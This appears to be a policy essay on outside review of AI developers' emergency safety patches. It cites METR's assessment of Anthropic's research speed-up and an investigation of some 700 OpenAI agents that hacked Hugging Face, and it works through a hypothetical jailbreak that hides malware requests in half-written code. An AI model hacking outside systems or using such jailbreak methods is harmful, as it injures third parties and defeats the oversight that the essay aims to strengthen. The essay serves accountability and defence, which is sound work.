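METR's work at Anthropic is a good example of what an outside reviewer can find with internal access, although METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not an emergency change. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

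In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up research by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

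In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report's wording was accurate but made the result sound further from that threshold than it was. Someone who read only the public report could not have compared its wording with the result. A reviewer of an emergency patch might similarly find that a developer's "more than 99% blocked" was 99.1% on easy variants and much lower on hard ones.

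An outside reviewer can also reject the reasoning behind a claim. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. This is a useful model for reviewing a patch. If a patch may be safe but the developer's tests don't show it, the reviewer should ask for better tests before signing.

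Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

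These rights let readers see where evidence is missing, but not check whether METR interpreted it correctly. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The published benchmark analysis gives 1.9 times, but other reasonable analytical choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can't examine the other evidence that made METR more confident in its overall judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

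*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, records that Anthropic declined to provide the full report because publication could help competitors. On 4 December Byrne asked for a confidential copy. This is a fair request, because commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold a document from officials who can keep it confidential than to withhold it from the public.

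Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper objection to relying on auditors. Companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This objection is weaker for most emergency patches, because an outsider can check whether two hashes match, or count how many harmless requests a classifier blocks, without a theory of how AI might escape control.

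A developer should also withhold less information about a patch. It has good reason to withhold the working jailbreak and a classifier's exact threshold, because attackers could use them. Dates, numbers of tests and false positive rates would rarely help an attacker, so the developer should publish them and let the reviewer disclose any that the developer removes.

Eleven weeks is far too long for a 14-day review, but outsiders can work faster on narrower questions. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed how roughly 700 agents had coordinated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals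 How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

But they couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. A developer should therefore keep runnable copies of the old and new versions, isolated from users, until the review of an emergency change is complete. At Anthropic, METR didn't request or receive access to try the unreleased models. It could study the pace of research without using them, but a reviewer can't test a patch without sending requests to the patched model.

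### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, 1% of which involve unfinished code. At 10 p.m. on a Monday, a researcher reports a jailbreak that hides requests for malware inside half-written programs. The developer changes a classifier and the system prompt overnight.

| Time | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Staff reproduce the jailbreak in 41 of 50 attempts. |
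| Hour 1 | The approver on duty declares an emergency. The technique is on a public forum, and the previous classifier has the same weakness, so a rollback wouldn't help. |
| Hour 5 | Engineers finish the short tests. The jailbreak fails in all 50 attempts. Refusals in a set of 2,000 harmless requests rise from 20 to 24. The staged rollout begins. |
| Hour 7 | The new classifier and a new line in the prompt, which tells the model to be wary of completing unfinished code, reach all users. The full tests start, both on the whole patch and on the new classifier with the old prompt. |
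| Hour 20 | A reviewer from another team compares hashes. Eleven of 12 server groups match the approval record, but one still runs the old classifier. Engineers correct it an hour later. |
| Hour 23 | A search of stored conversations shows that 38 accounts used the technique 212 times before the fix. The reviewer confirms the emergency. |
| Day 5 | The reviewer sorts refusals by subject and finds a sharp rise for unfinished code. |
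| Day 6 | Tests of all four combinations identify the prompt line as the cause. Engineers remove it and keep the classifier. |
| Day 12 | Security staff trace every training example for the classifier and find no sign of tampering. |
| Day 13 | The full tests of the new classifier with the old prompt finish and show no other regression. |
| Day 14 | The reviewer signs the decision to keep the classifier and leave the prompt line out. |
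| Day 30 | The reviewer checks the follow-up work and closes the record. |

The reviewer confirms that the situation was an emergency, even though a user had reported the same technique four days earlier to an inbox that nobody was reading. The full tests take 13 days, so they couldn't have finished in time even if staff had started them when the report arrived. The blameless review finds that a reorganisation had left the inbox without an owner, and the company assigns one.

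The short tests missed the problem with the prompt because only about 20 of the 2,000 harmless requests involved unfinished code. Refusals rose only from 20 to 24, which could easily have been chance. On day 6, the reviewer runs 1,000 variants of the jailbreak and 1,000 harmless requests about unfinished code on each combination.

| Combination | Jailbreak variants that worked | Harmless requests refused |
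|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, old prompt | 790 | 20 |
| New classifier, old prompt | 9 | 24 |
| Old classifier, new prompt | 340 | 186 |
| New classifier, new prompt | 7 | 190 |

With the new classifier in place, the prompt line stops only two more attacks per 1,000, a difference that could be chance, and it causes almost all the extra refusals. The service handles 100,000 conversations about unfinished code a day, so the whole patch refuses about 17,000 more harmless requests a day than the old system did, or roughly 100,000 by day 6. The classifier alone would add about 400 a day.

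Rolling back the whole patch would let the jailbreak work again, so the reviewer orders a partial reversal. The full tests were already running on the remaining combination of changes, so the reversal doesn't delay the review, although this doubled the computing required.

If the team had missed the day 7 deadline for checking variants and false positives, the company would have kept the patch and sent requests about unfinished code to a less capable model until the results arrived.

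By day 30, testers have found one variant that gets past the new classifier after 90 hours of work. It works on only three of 50 requests, so the company schedules another round of retraining as a normal change. Engineers have added 200 requests about unfinished code to the short tests. An automatic alert for mismatched hashes, which would have caught the outdated server group within minutes, is late, and its owner has until day 45. The company publishes the timeline, test counts and refusal rates but withholds the prompts that still work.
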